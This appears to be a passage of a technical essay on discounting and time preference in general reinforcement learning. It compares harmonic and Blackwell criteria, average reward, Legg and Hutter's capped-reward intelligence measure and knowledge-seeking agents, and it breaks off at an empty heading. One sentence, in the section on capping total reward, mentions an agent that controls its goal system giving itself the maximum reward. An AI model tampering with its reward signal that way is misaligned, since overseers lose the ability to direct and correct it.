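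The planner may be responsible. It samples possible futures instead of checking them all, and it weighs the discounted rewards against a fixed constant that makes it try new sequences of actions. As the power discount's weights shrink with age, that constant has more influence, and the planner may have found the six-step path only after it began to explore more widely. A delayed reward of 30 instead of 1,000 would make a better test, because the weights alone would then imply a switch at around step 10.

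### What the designer still chooses

Harmonic discounting ranks policies in every environment when rewards are bounded, guarantees an optimal policy, and keeps plans consistent. It may not avoid a time parameter, however, because someone has to choose the shape of the discount sequence. Hutter's formulas for several shapes give very different effective horizons.

| Weight of step k | Effective horizon at age k | At age 100 | At age 10,000 |
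|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵏ | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1/k³ | about 0.41k | 41 | 4,100 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/k^1.5 | about 3k | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1/k^1.1 | about 1,023k | 102,300 | 10.2 million |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

The exponent is a pure number rather than a number of steps, which is an improvement on γ. But it still determines how much of the future matters, and the agent could not learn from any observation that 1.5 is a better exponent than 2. Hutter recognized this problem and argued that the ratio of horizon to age should be of the order of 1, because any other choice would need a justification. This argument rules out a ratio of 1,023 but doesn't settle whether the ratio should be 1 or 3. The universal discount has no exponent, but it depends on the programming language used to measure program length.

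Someone also has to decide which step counts as the first. A robot might train for a million steps in simulation before its owner puts it to work. It then starts work with a horizon of a million steps if its age includes the simulation, but only one step if its age is counted from delivery.

A harmonic agent is very short-sighted at its first step, because it puts half of its total weight on that step. Suppose its first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 now and nothing ever again, or nothing now and 0.9 at every later step. The first option is worth 0.5 and the second 0.45, so it takes the first. Faced with the same choice at age 100, it would put less than 1% of its weight on the present step and choose the second.

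One fix is to start the count at 101 instead of 1, which gives a new agent a horizon of 101 steps and leads it to make the better choice. But the offset of 100 is itself a number of steps, so an engineer who doubles the rate of decisions would have to double the offset to keep the agent's preferences the same. Gutin and Farias used an offset of 100 in their experiments and found that other values made little difference, and their guarantee holds for any positive offset. That makes sense for a bandit, where the agent can always go back to the other arm and a poor start loses only a limited amount of reward. In a general environment, the first few actions can be irreversible, and the agent takes them while the offset still determines most of its horizon.

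## The case for an infinite horizon or average reward

A designer who uses harmonic discounting still has to choose the shape of the discount and which step counts as the first. Another approach drops the weights and goes back to adding up the agent's rewards. The designer then asks which behaviour remains best as the end date moves further away. There are several ways to make this question precise, and some of them leave the designer almost nothing to choose in environments with finitely many states.

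### Actions that stay optimal as the lifetime grows

Hutter proposed an infinite-horizon version of AIXI that works for any agent with finitely many actions. His construction starts by defining a(m), for each lifetime m, as the action at step k that maximises the expected sum of rewards from step k to step m.

1. Collect a(m), a(m + 1), a(m + 2) and so on into a set A(m). This set holds every action that is best for some lifetime of m steps or more.
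2. Increase m. The sets can lose actions but never gain any, because A(m + 1) is A(m) with at most one action removed.
3. Keep the actions that belong to A(m) for every m. These are the actions that are best for infinitely many lifetimes, and the agent takes any one of them.

If the agent has finitely many actions, at least one always survives. There are infinitely many lifetimes, so some action must be best for infinitely many of them. With infinitely many actions, it is possible that none survives. Suppose the agent has to name a number n at the first step and then receives a single reward of (n − 1)/n at step n. For a lifetime of m steps the best number is m, so no number is best for infinitely many lifetimes, and none survives.

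Of the steady and investing policies from the start of this report, the construction keeps only investing, because investing is better for every lifetime above 200 steps. The construction can also keep more than one action. In an example from Jonsson's *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (2017), the agent's first action determines whether it receives 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … or c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, where c is between 0 and 2. The stream that starts with 2 is ahead by 2 − c after an odd number of steps and behind by c after an even number. Each action is therefore best for infinitely many lifetimes, so the agent may take either.

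### The worker who never takes a holiday

Hutter also found an environment in which his construction fails badly. An agent must work for √l days in a row to earn l days of holiday, so ten days of work earn up to 100 days of holiday. The reward is 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work.

If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. Splitting the work into shorter periods is worse. For example, an agent that alternates between two days of work and four days off spends only about two thirds of its life on holiday. In general, for a lifetime of s + s² days, the best plan is s days of work followed by s² days of holiday.

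| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Days of holiday | Share of life on holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Suppose the agent has worked for ten days and has no fixed lifetime. If it were going to live for 110 days, it would start its holiday on day 11. But for the two longer lifetimes in the table, and for infinitely many others, the best action on day 11 is to keep working. The same is true on day 101, on day 1,001 and on every other day, so the agent works forever and earns nothing. As the lifetime grows, the best plan approaches a life of pure holiday, but the policy in the limit includes no holiday.

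Hutter calls this kind of failure "Immortal agents are lazy", though the agent in this example never stops working. The agent already knows the environment perfectly, so the failure isn't one of learning. Hutter expected AIXI to fail in the same way once it had discovered the rule.

A very large finite lifetime doesn't solve the problem either. With the lifetime of 2^(2^16) steps that Hutter considered, the agent would work for about 2^(2^15) days, a number with nearly 10,000 digits, before taking its first day off. Any discount with a finite sum avoids this, because an optimal policy then exists and working forever isn't optimal.

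Hutter conjectured that the limit leads to correct behaviour in environments he called "weakly separable", a term he used loosely for several conditions. One is that AIXI's share of wrong decisions shrinks to zero over time. Another is that the best action stops changing once the lifetime is long enough. By his own account, the worker's environment meets this second condition, so it can't be enough. He suspected that the environment violates some other condition, because rewards there can depend on actions from the very distant past. The conjecture is hard to test until someone says which condition matters.

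Hutter returned to the question six years later in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), which lists 28 problems. One is whether AIXI's behaviour depends in any essential way on its parameters, including the lifetime m and the programming language. He expected that it doesn't, and ranked this problem last in importance or interest. He noted that m can go to infinity in some special classes of environment, but the universal mixture belongs to none of them. His expectation now looks too optimistic, because Leike's later results show that the programming language can matter a great deal, and the worker example shows that the lifetime can too.

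### Average reward

We can give each policy a single number for the agent's whole infinite lifetime, instead of asking which action is best for ever longer lifetimes. The most common choice is the average reward, the limit of (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m as m goes to infinity. The steady policy has an average of 1 and the investing policy has an average of 2.

Average reward also solves the worker's problem. The agent can work for one day and take one off, work for two and take four off, work for three and take nine off, and so on. After ten rounds it has spent 87.5% of its life on holiday, and after 100 rounds 98.5%. Its average reward approaches 1, the highest possible value, while working forever averages 0.

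The main defect of average reward is that the rewards in any finite period don't affect it. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then behaves perfectly gets the same average as one that behaves perfectly from the start. In Jonsson's example, the two reward streams have the same average even if c is a million, so an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to prefer a million now to 2 now.

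This indifference can also lead to endless delay. Suppose pressing a button once brings a reward of 1 at every later step. Pressing it at step 1 or at step 1,000,000 leads to the same average of 1. At each step, the agent loses nothing by waiting one more step, but if it always waits, its average is 0. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, describe a similar trap for undiscounted sums. In their example, the agent can leave a state to collect a reward of 1, or stay and leave later. If we judge each action by the best total that can follow it, leaving and staying both have a value of 1. An agent that chooses by these values may stay forever and collect nothing.

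Undiscounted sums have an important practical use in training language models. Lee and Ryu point out that recent work in this area sets γ = 1 and gives one finite reward at the end of each response. The sum is finite because the rewards stop. In their analysis, Lee and Ryu assume that total gains and total losses are both finite under every policy. The expected reward must therefore be zero in any state to which the agent is certain to keep returning, which rules out an agent that earns rewards forever.

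For agents that do earn rewards forever, average reward is the usual alternative, but it is harder to work with than a discounted sum. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) notes that a tiny change in a policy can drastically change its average reward. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance at every step of leaving a good state for a bad one from which it can't return. It will eventually leave, so its average is that of the bad state. If it had no chance of leaving, its average would be that of the good state.

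Linear programming can efficiently find a policy with the highest average reward when the MDP is finite and known. But Grand-Clément and Petrik report that nearly all recent algorithms for this task need strong assumptions about the environment. A common one, called unichain, is that every policy leads to a single group of states that the agent keeps revisiting. Checking whether an MDP satisfies this assumption is NP-hard, even when the MDP is known.

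Early rewards do not affect the long-run average, which can help a learning agent. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, it can explore for any finite time without lowering its average. Boone and Tuynman (2025) assume such an environment in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, because a learner could otherwise get trapped among poor states while exploring. General reinforcement learning does not allow that assumption. If an initial choice between two actions determines all later rewards, the average ranks the outcomes correctly, but no learner can find out which action is right before taking it.

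### Choosing between policies with the same average

One way to make the early steps count again is to use the average only as the first test and to break ties with a second one. Boone and Tuynman call the average reward of a policy its gain, and write it g. Its bias is the total amount by which its rewards exceed the gain, that is, the limit of

(r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + … + (rₘ − g).

Hutter calls the same idea differential gain. If an agent presses the button at step n, it earns 0 for n steps and 1 at every later step, so its gain is 1 and its bias is −n. Pressing the button immediately is now better than waiting.

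If the running total keeps oscillating, the bias is the average of that total over time. For rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the gain is 1/2 and the running total alternates between 1/2 and 0, so the bias is 1/4. For 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the bias is −1/4.

Hutter notes that differential gain is well defined in MDPs with a single group of states that the agent keeps revisiting. In more general environments, it may be infinite, or it may not exist because the running total does not converge in any sense. He considers infinite values acceptable because they can still be ordered. But two policies with the same infinite value can differ greatly in the reward they earn. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step except the perfect squares, and another earns 1 at every step except the powers of two. After a million steps, the first has lost 1,000 units of reward and the second only 20. Both have a gain of 1 and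 a differential gain of minus infinity, so the criterion ranks them equally.

Another way to break ties is to compare running totals of reward directly. Under the overtaking criterion, one policy is at least as good as another if any shortfall in its total eventually shrinks to zero. This is close to the rule that Bowling and colleagues use for infinite lives, and it too leaves some policies unranked, including the two in Jonsson's example. Jonsson mentions that even some ergodic MDPs have no overtaking-optimal policy.

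Averaging the lead over time removes this problem. In Jonsson's example, the lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its average is 1 − c, and the stream that starts with 2 is better if c is less than 1. Jonsson calls this criterion average overtaking. In finite MDPs, an optimal policy exists under this criterion, and the criterion agrees with using bias to break ties between policies with equal gain.

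Jonsson also gives a reason to think that this is the right criterion, at least for finite MDPs. He starts from five axioms about which reward streams are better than others:

- Increasing the reward of one step, without reducing any other, makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both stop at the same late enough step, it is at least as good when neither stops.
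- Placing the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change which is better.
- Adding the same amounts to two streams, step by step, doesn't change which is better.

Discounting violates the axiom about swapping rewards, and average reward violates the axiom about increasing them. Stationary policies choose each action based only on the current state. Jonsson proves that any stationary policy that is optimal under a ranking satisfying all five axioms is also optimal under average overtaking. A designer who accepts the axioms therefore has no exponent or time scale to choose. The swapping axiom is a strong assumption about time, because it rules out any impatience, but a designer can state and defend it without picking a number.

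This argument does not extend to general environments. Jonsson cites a theorem that no explicit rule can satisfy the axioms about increasing and swapping rewards and still rank every pair of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The theorem doesn't matter in a finite MDP, because the expected rewards of a stationary policy settle into a repeating pattern, but a general environment can produce any sequence. An explicit objective for such environments must therefore leave some pairs unranked, ignore some improvements, or treat some steps differently from others. This is a serious obstacle to replacing discounting with any criterion of this kind.

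### Blackwell optimality

Another option is to keep the geometric discount without choosing a specific γ. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1. Between the steady and investing policies, investing is better for every γ above 0.9931, so it is Blackwell-optimal, and no one has to choose between a γ of 0.995 and 0.999.

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof. The values v of a fixed policy satisfy v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected reward in each state and P lists the probabilities of moving between states. Solving these equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero for every γ or zero for only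 finitely many. Since there are finitely many policies and states, there is some γ below 1 after which the ranking of the policies in each state stops changing. A policy that is optimal for one γ above that point is therefore optimal for every γ between that point and 1.

*Blackwell optimality* also guarantees the highest possible average reward, but it is stricter. Boone and Tuynman describe a series of tests (gain, then bias, then further tie-breakers), and a Blackwell-optimal policy passes all of them.

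*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Blackwell criterion to train models to answer correctly in short responses. Suppose two policies are right 90% of the time, one taking 1,000 steps and the other 400, and a third is right 85% of the time and takes 50. At γ = 0.999, the 50-step policy has the highest value because its speed outweighs its lower accuracy. For every γ above about 0.9998 and below 1, the 400-step policy is best. Among the most accurate policies, the Blackwell criterion selects the one that takes the fewest steps.

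It can still disagree with the overtaking criterion. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) describes an agent trying to reach a target state, where one action is overtaking-optimal but another has a higher value for every γ close to 1. For example, suppose action a gives a 40% chance of reaching the target at every step, while action b gives a 50% chance at the first step and 35% at each later one. Action b takes 2.43 steps on average and action a takes 2.5, so b has the higher value when γ is close to 1. But from the fourth step on, an agent that chose a is more likely to have reached the target already. Neither criterion requires the designer to choose a horizon, but the designer still has to decide whether a short average wait matters more than a low chance of a very long one.

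The proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists requires finitely many states. In the earlier example, an agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k for first acting at step k, so its environment needs a separate state for every step. The best step to act is 10 at γ = 0.99, 32 at γ = 0.999, and 100 at γ = 0.9999. It keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every γ above a threshold. In general reinforcement learning, every history can act as a new state, so this problem can arise easily.

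Finding the threshold is difficult even in a finite MDP. Grand-Clément and Petrik calculate a γ that is certain to be high enough, but they need the exact rewards and transition probabilities. An estimate may not be good enough, because the threshold can jump. Suppose an agent can give up a one-off reward of 3 to increase every later reward by θ. This is worthwhile only for γ above 0.9967 if θ is 0.01, only for γ above 0.99997 if θ is 0.0001, and never if θ is exactly 0.

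Boone and Tuynman study a very similar case. One policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ, but the first does better at the start. If θ is 0, the early rewards should decide between them, but no finite amount of noisy data can prove that θ is exactly 0. Their algorithm therefore treats two actions as tied when the estimated difference between them is within a tolerance, and then applies the next test. The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. They prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy shrinks to zero, whether the goal is the best gain, the best bias or Blackwell optimality.

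However, the agent usually can't tell when it has found the right policy. Boone and Tuynman show that it can stop after a finite time with any desired level of confidence if and only if the MDP has exactly one "Bellman-optimal" policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if no other action in any state looks better when judged by the policy's own gain and bias, comparing actions first on gain and then, if they tie, on bias. Several policies can be Bellman-optimal even if only one of them has the best bias. In the example with θ = 0, both policies are Bellman-optimal, so the agent can never certify which one is right. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm also always chooses its actions at random, so it identifies a good policy without following it.

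### When average and discounted value agree

Average reward has one more use, as a way to check how well a discounting agent does in the long run. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter compares two numbers for the same sequence of rewards. One is the average reward from step 1 to step m, as m goes to infinity. The other is the normalised discounted value at step k, as k goes to infinity. He assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the discount weights have a finite sum and never increase. The environment can be anything at all. He proves three results:

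- If the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, and the average reward has a limit, then the discounted value has the same limit.
- If the effective horizon grows at most in proportion to age, and the discounted value has a limit, then the average reward has the same limit.
- If both limits exist, they are equal, however the horizon grows.

The conditions concern what Hutter calls the quasi-horizon, Γₖ/γₖ, which is the remaining weight divided by the weight of the present step. For harmonic discounting, the quasi-horizon is k + 1, so both conditions hold, and if either limit exists, so does the other. For geometric discounting, it is always 1/(1 − γ), so only the slow-growth condition holds.

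The proof of the first result splits the discount weights from step k onward into horizontal layers. Because the weights never increase, every layer can start at step k and have a constant height. The layer that ends at step j has height γⱼ − γⱼ₊₁, and the rewards under it sum to the total up to step j minus the total before step k. The discounted value is therefore a combination of ordinary averages. If those averages stay within ε of their limit from some step on, the discounted value at any later age k is within (1 + 2kγₖ/Γₖ)ε of the same limit. For harmonic discounting, this is always less than 3ε. For geometric discounting, kγₖ/Γₖ grows without limit, so the bound is useless.

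For the second result, Hutter reverses this argument and writes the average reward as a combination of discounted values. The third result must also cover discounts whose horizons alternate between fast and slow growth. For these, he applies the layer argument only at the ages where the bound stays small. Finding the limit at those ages is enough because he assumes that the discounted value has a limit.

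Three sequences of 0s and 1s show why the conditions matter.

| Rewards | Average reward | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Harmonic | Weights 1/(k ln² k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Tends to 1/2 | Alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | Tends to 1/2 | Tends to 1/2 |
| Blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | Tends to 1/2 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | Tends to 1/2 | Tends to 1/2 |
| Blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Tends to 1/2 |

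With rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, a geometric agent's value is 1/(1 + γ) when the next reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) when it is 0. At γ = 0.9 these are 0.526 and 0.474, and the gap stays the same because the agent's horizon doesn't grow. A harmonic agent's value also goes up and down, but by less and less. It is 0.4975 at step 100 and 0.5025 at step 101.

The doubling blocks are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. Each block is longer than everything before it, so the average never converges. It is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of 0s and close to 2/3 at the end of every long block of 1s. At the start of a block of 1s, a harmonic agent has half of its remaining weight on that block, a quarter on the 0s after it, an eighth on the next 1s and so on, which gives a value of 2/3. At the start of a block of 0s, its value is 1/3. With weights of 1/(k ln² k), the horizon at step k is about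 k², so it spans more and more blocks as the agent ages, and the agent's value slowly approaches 1/2.

The requirement that the weights never increase is also necessary. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the weights are zero on every odd step, the discounted value is always 0, while the average is 1/2. The theorems don't cover the universal discount because its weights rise and fall.

These results compare two ways of measuring the same sequence of rewards, so they don't imply that agents with different objectives will act alike. For example, a harmonic agent at its first step prefers a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards to nothing now and 0.9 at every later step. Its average reward and discounted value both tend to 0 if it takes the 1 and to 0.9 if it waits, so the theorem holds either way. But an agent that maximises average reward would choose to wait.

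Two agents can also choose differently and still have the same limits. If agents are offered a one-time choice at age 10 between 1 unit of reward now and 3 units ten steps later, a harmonic agent takes the 1 unit and an undiscounted agent waits for the 3. Both get the same average reward, because a single difference of 2 units has no effect on an infinite average. They also get the same limiting discounted value, because once an agent is old enough, both rewards are in its past and no longer count.

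## The case for bounding the total reward

Average reward and its refinements change how the agent adds up rewards. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) instead keep the plain sum and restrict the rewards so that the sum can never be infinite. Their longer article, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defends the idea in more detail.

Hutter and Shane Legg, then his doctoral student, wanted to measure a machine's intelligence with a single number. They understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so they had to score every agent in every environment. With a geometric discount, the ranking of agents can depend on γ, as it did for the steady and investing policies, but Legg and Hutter wanted one definition of intelligence for all agents. They considered harmonic discounting but thought they had found something simpler.

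### A cap on what the environment can pay

Legg and Hutter point out that a discount does two jobs. It keeps the sum of rewards finite, and it settles how much early rewards count compared with late ones. They replace it with one condition on the environment: whatever the agent does, the total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

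and the intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ that meet the condition.

The agent doesn't discount. A reward of 0.1 counts the same at step 5 as at step 5 million, so the agent's plans are consistent in the simplest way the time-consistency theorem allows. If early success matters more in some environment, that environment has to give a larger reward for it.

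*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the cap on total reward as a "technical constraint", and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows Legg and Hutter in leaving any discounting to the environments. But the cap is more than technical, because it makes the timing of rewards a fact about the world that the agent has to learn like any other.

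### Discounts inside environments

For any computable environment with rewards between 0 and 1, and any computable discount function whose weights sum to at most 1, we can build a second environment that runs the first but gives reward γₜrₜ at step t instead of rₜ. Its total reward can't exceed the sum of the weights, so it meets the condition. An agent that adds up its rewards in the second environment gets exactly the discounted sum from the first. The class of environments that meet the condition therefore includes a discounted version of the first environment for every such discount function. Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as an easy way to bound an environment's total reward.

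A program for the second environment needs a program for the first, a program for the discount and a fixed amount of code to combine them. The agent's prior over environments therefore contains, in effect, a prior over reward schedules, which gives simple schedules more weight than complicated ones. A geometric schedule with γ = 1/2, for example, takes only a few bits to describe, while one with γ = 0.73519 takes more.

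Suppose a new agent with this prior knows everything about its environment except the reward schedule. The weight it gives to step t is then the average of γₜ under the prior. One possible schedule gives all the reward at step t, and its program only has to specify t, so the average is at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K(t)). Leonid Levin's coding theorem gives an upper bound of the same form. The agent therefore starts with Hutter's universal discount, up to a constant factor. This discount comes from the prior rather than being built in, so experience can change it.

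The construction fails if there are only finitely many different percepts, as Legg and Hutter assume, because there must then be a smallest positive reward. If it is 0.01, the environment can give a positive reward at most 100 times, so the rewards cannot keep shrinking forever. To avoid this, the environment can secretly pick a single step, choosing step t with probability γₜ, and give the agent rₜ at that step and nothing at any other. The total still never exceeds 1, and its expected value is again the sum of all the γₜrₜ.

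### How experience changes the agent's patience

Suppose an agent gets a score between 0 and 1 each day, and its only reward is its score on a single hidden day. Until that reward day comes, each day has a 1/2 chance of being it in the early-reward environment and a 1/10 chance in the late-reward environment. These chances correspond to geometric discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. The agent initially considers the two environments equally likely.

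Every day, the agent can give up 0.1 of that day's score to add 0.3 to its score three days later. The table shows what the agent does before the added score arrives.

| Day | Probability of the late-paying environment | Weight of the score three days later, relative to today's | Present value of the 0.3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.068 | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.085 | Refuse |
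| 3 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.109 | Accept |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.181 | Accept |
| 11 | 0.997 | 0.72 | 0.216 | Accept |

Each day without a payday multiplies the odds of the late-paying environment by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. An agent sure of early payment would use a relative weight of 0.125 and always refuse, while one sure of late payment would use 0.729 and always accept. The uncertain agent's weight moves from near 0.125 to near 0.729 as it observes more days without a payday.

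Its preferences don't reverse over time. On day 1, it already plans to accept the day-3 offer if payday hasn't come by then. Mathematically, this is the same as the uncertain hazard rate that Fedus and colleagues studied, with payday in place of death.

The best argument for bounding the total reward is that it lets an agent learn to wait, whereas no observation can lengthen a fixed effective horizon. However, the agent can learn about future rewards only to the extent that past rewards predict them. An environment that gives no reward for a million steps and then a reward of 1 looks, until that reward, exactly like one that never gives any. Until then, how likely the agent considers each environment relative to the other depends only on its prior, which in turn depends on the programming language used to define it.

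### What the cap rules out

An environment that gives a reward of 0.001 at every step forever is about as simple as an environment can be, but the condition excludes it because the total would pass 1 at step 1,001. After 900 of these rewards, an agent that considers only environments meeting the condition would be certain that at most 100 more of the same size could follow, however regular the rewards had been. The 1,001st reward would have probability zero under every hypothesis, so updating on it with Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

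A 2012 forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, briefly raises this objection. It calls the bound "a constraint that does not reflect reality, and possibly an infinitely important one", and asks how to remove it. The worry about importance makes sense to anyone who thinks each day of an endless life could matter as much as the one before. The bound also restricts what the agent can care about, because under any fixed reward schedule with a finite total, there is some date after which all the remaining days together carry less than 1% of the weight.

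One commenter replied that without a bound we might be comparing infinities. That is a reason to have some rule, but not necessarily a bound, since average overtaking compares endless reward streams without one, at least in finite MDPs. The same commenter guessed that the theory uses a fixed horizon so that each prediction program needs to run for only a finite time, because otherwise AIXI would be "doubly uncomputable". This may be a good defence of a fixed lifetime, but it doesn't justify capping the total reward. Even with a cap, nearly all of the reward can come at an arbitrarily late step, so a planner can't tell when it has looked far enough ahead, whereas it could with a known discount function.

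Legg and Hutter had already considered a version of the objection. They say that a limit on total reward seems natural for a game like chess, but that it seems unreasonable to expect one in the universe. They reply that the universe contains no rewards. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when someone touches something hot. A more accurate model would consist of the agent, the environment, and a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. The limit would then apply only to the goal system. They don't want the agent to control the goal system, because a perfect agent would simply give itself the maximum reward. In their own model, they merge the goal system with the environment for simplicity.

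I find no fault with this as an answer about physics, but somebody still has to build the goal system.

 

Suppose the owner of a factory robot wants to reward every good day's work for as long as the robot runs. At 0.01 per day, the reward runs out after 100 good days, and from then on the robot has nothing to gain from anything it does. To keep paying forever, the owner has to make the payments shrink, perhaps as 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) or as 1/(t(t+1)), and that means choosing a discount function. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice because their measure adds up the agent's performance over all schedules at once. A working robot has only one reward signal, so the time parameter moves from the agent to the signal and the designer still has to supply it. (Finding a schedule that matches someone's real time preferences is a further problem.)

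The cap also doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The earlier environment that gives a single reward of (k − 1)/k for first acting at step k meets the condition but has no best time to act. A discount function with a finite sum prevents this by making late rewards small in every environment, whereas the cap doesn't limit how late an environment can give its rewards. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* names AIXI as the most intelligent agent under the measure, but the cap shows only that no agent can score above a certain level, not that any agent reaches the highest possible score. This is a problem mainly for an agent that is supposed to maximise the total, since a measure only has to give each agent a finite score.

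### Agents that seek information

An agent can learn only so much about its environment before its uncertainty runs out, so the total it can learn is limited without anyone imposing a cap. A knowledge-seeking agent uses what it learns as its utility and ignores rewards. Orseau proposed the first such agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It tries to explore its world as well as possible and needs no teacher. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen a prior and a class of environments. Nobody therefore has to design a reward signal or a schedule for it.

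Orseau's first agent looked for percepts it couldn't predict by maximising the entropy of its predictions, which is the average number of bits needed to record what happens. This works only in a deterministic world, where an agent fails to predict something only because it doesn't know enough. In a random world, the agent could mistake noise for information and stare forever at an untuned television, as Orseau explained in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Noise also brings back the problem of infinite sums, because a fair coin supplies one bit of entropy per toss for as long as the agent keeps tossing it.

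*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes how semimeasure loss can also mislead this agent. The agent has two equally likely hypotheses and two actions. The first action produces a percept only 10% of the time, but that percept reveals which hypothesis is true. The second produces a percept 50% of the time, and that percept is the same under both hypotheses. If the agent doesn't correct for the missing probability, the first action has an entropy of 0.43 bits and the second 0.5 bits, so the agent chooses the second and learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

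Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved the noise problem by using information gain instead. If w(ν) is the agent's weight on environment ν before some new percepts and w′(ν) is its weight afterwards, the gain is

IG = Σ w′(ν) log₂ [w′(ν)/w(ν)], summed over all environments ν.

An agent that shifts its probabilities for two environments from 50–50 to 90–10 gains 0.53 bits of information. Tossing a coin it knows is fair doesn't change those probabilities, so the agent gains nothing. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape.

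Leike defines information gain slightly differently, as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions can give different values for a single percept. If a surprise moves the agent's beliefs from 90–10 back to 50–50, their entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, which is a loss by Leike's definition, but the formula above gives a gain of 0.74 bits. The two definitions give the same average over everything the agent thinks might happen.

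### Why the prior limits the total gain

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows with a short argument that an agent can't expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior.

1. Suppose that ν is the true environment. Each percept multiplies the agent's weight on ν by some factor, and we record the logarithm of that factor.
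2. Over n steps, these logarithms add up to log₂ [wₙ(ν)/w(ν)], where wₙ(ν) is the weight after step n. All the weights in between cancel.
3. No weight can exceed 1, so this sum is at most log₂ [1/w(ν)].
4. The agent doesn't know which environment is true, so it averages over all of them, using its starting weights. The average of the sums in step 2 is its expected information gain, and the average of the limits in step 3 is Σ w(ν) log₂ [1/w(ν)], the entropy of the prior.

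However long the agent runs, the information it expects to gain can't exceed the entropy of its prior. With 1,024 equally likely environments, that entropy is 10 bits. An agent that can ask yes-or-no questions could identify its environment in ten steps, and further steps would add no information. If there are only two possible environments and the agent starts out 99% sure of one, it expects to gain at most 0.08 bits.

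These figures describe what the agent expects. If the true environment had a starting weight of only 1/1,000, the gains the agent expects along the way could add up to as much as 1,000 times the entropy on average, which is still finite. Cohen and colleagues use this limit to show that their agent Inq, which maximises reward but sometimes explores, explores less and less over time, because it is more likely to take an exploratory action when it expects to learn more from it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) applies the same limit to an agent that leaves exploration to a human mentor. In *Entropic Regret I*, the entropy of the prior appears in a bound on a learner's regret, because in that setting the agent learns something from every episode that adds to its regret.

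### When finite entropy is enough

If the entropy is finite, every policy has a finite expected gain, so the agent can compare policies without a discount or a cap. But it still has no reason to act soon. If a box hides a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the agent gains one bit of information whether it opens the box now or in a million steps. It can therefore put off opening it forever, just as an agent that maximises average reward can with the button. If first opening the box at step k instead reveals the bit with probability (k − 1)/k and otherwise destroys it, the agent always expects to gain more by waiting another step.

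If a finite number of tests would resolve all uncertainty and the tests stay available, a tie-breaking rule that favours finishing sooner is enough to make the agent act. In general, though, finite entropy makes the sums finite but does not ensure that the agent acts.

The published agents all have some further rule about time. Orseau's 2011 proof of optimality covers a particular class of horizon functions, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives its agents a finite lifetime. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, but its total probability of following those of length m is at most 1/(m(m+1)), the sequence used in harmonic discounting. Inq also discounts its rewards, and its horizon must stay bounded as the agent ages.

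### When the entropy is infinite

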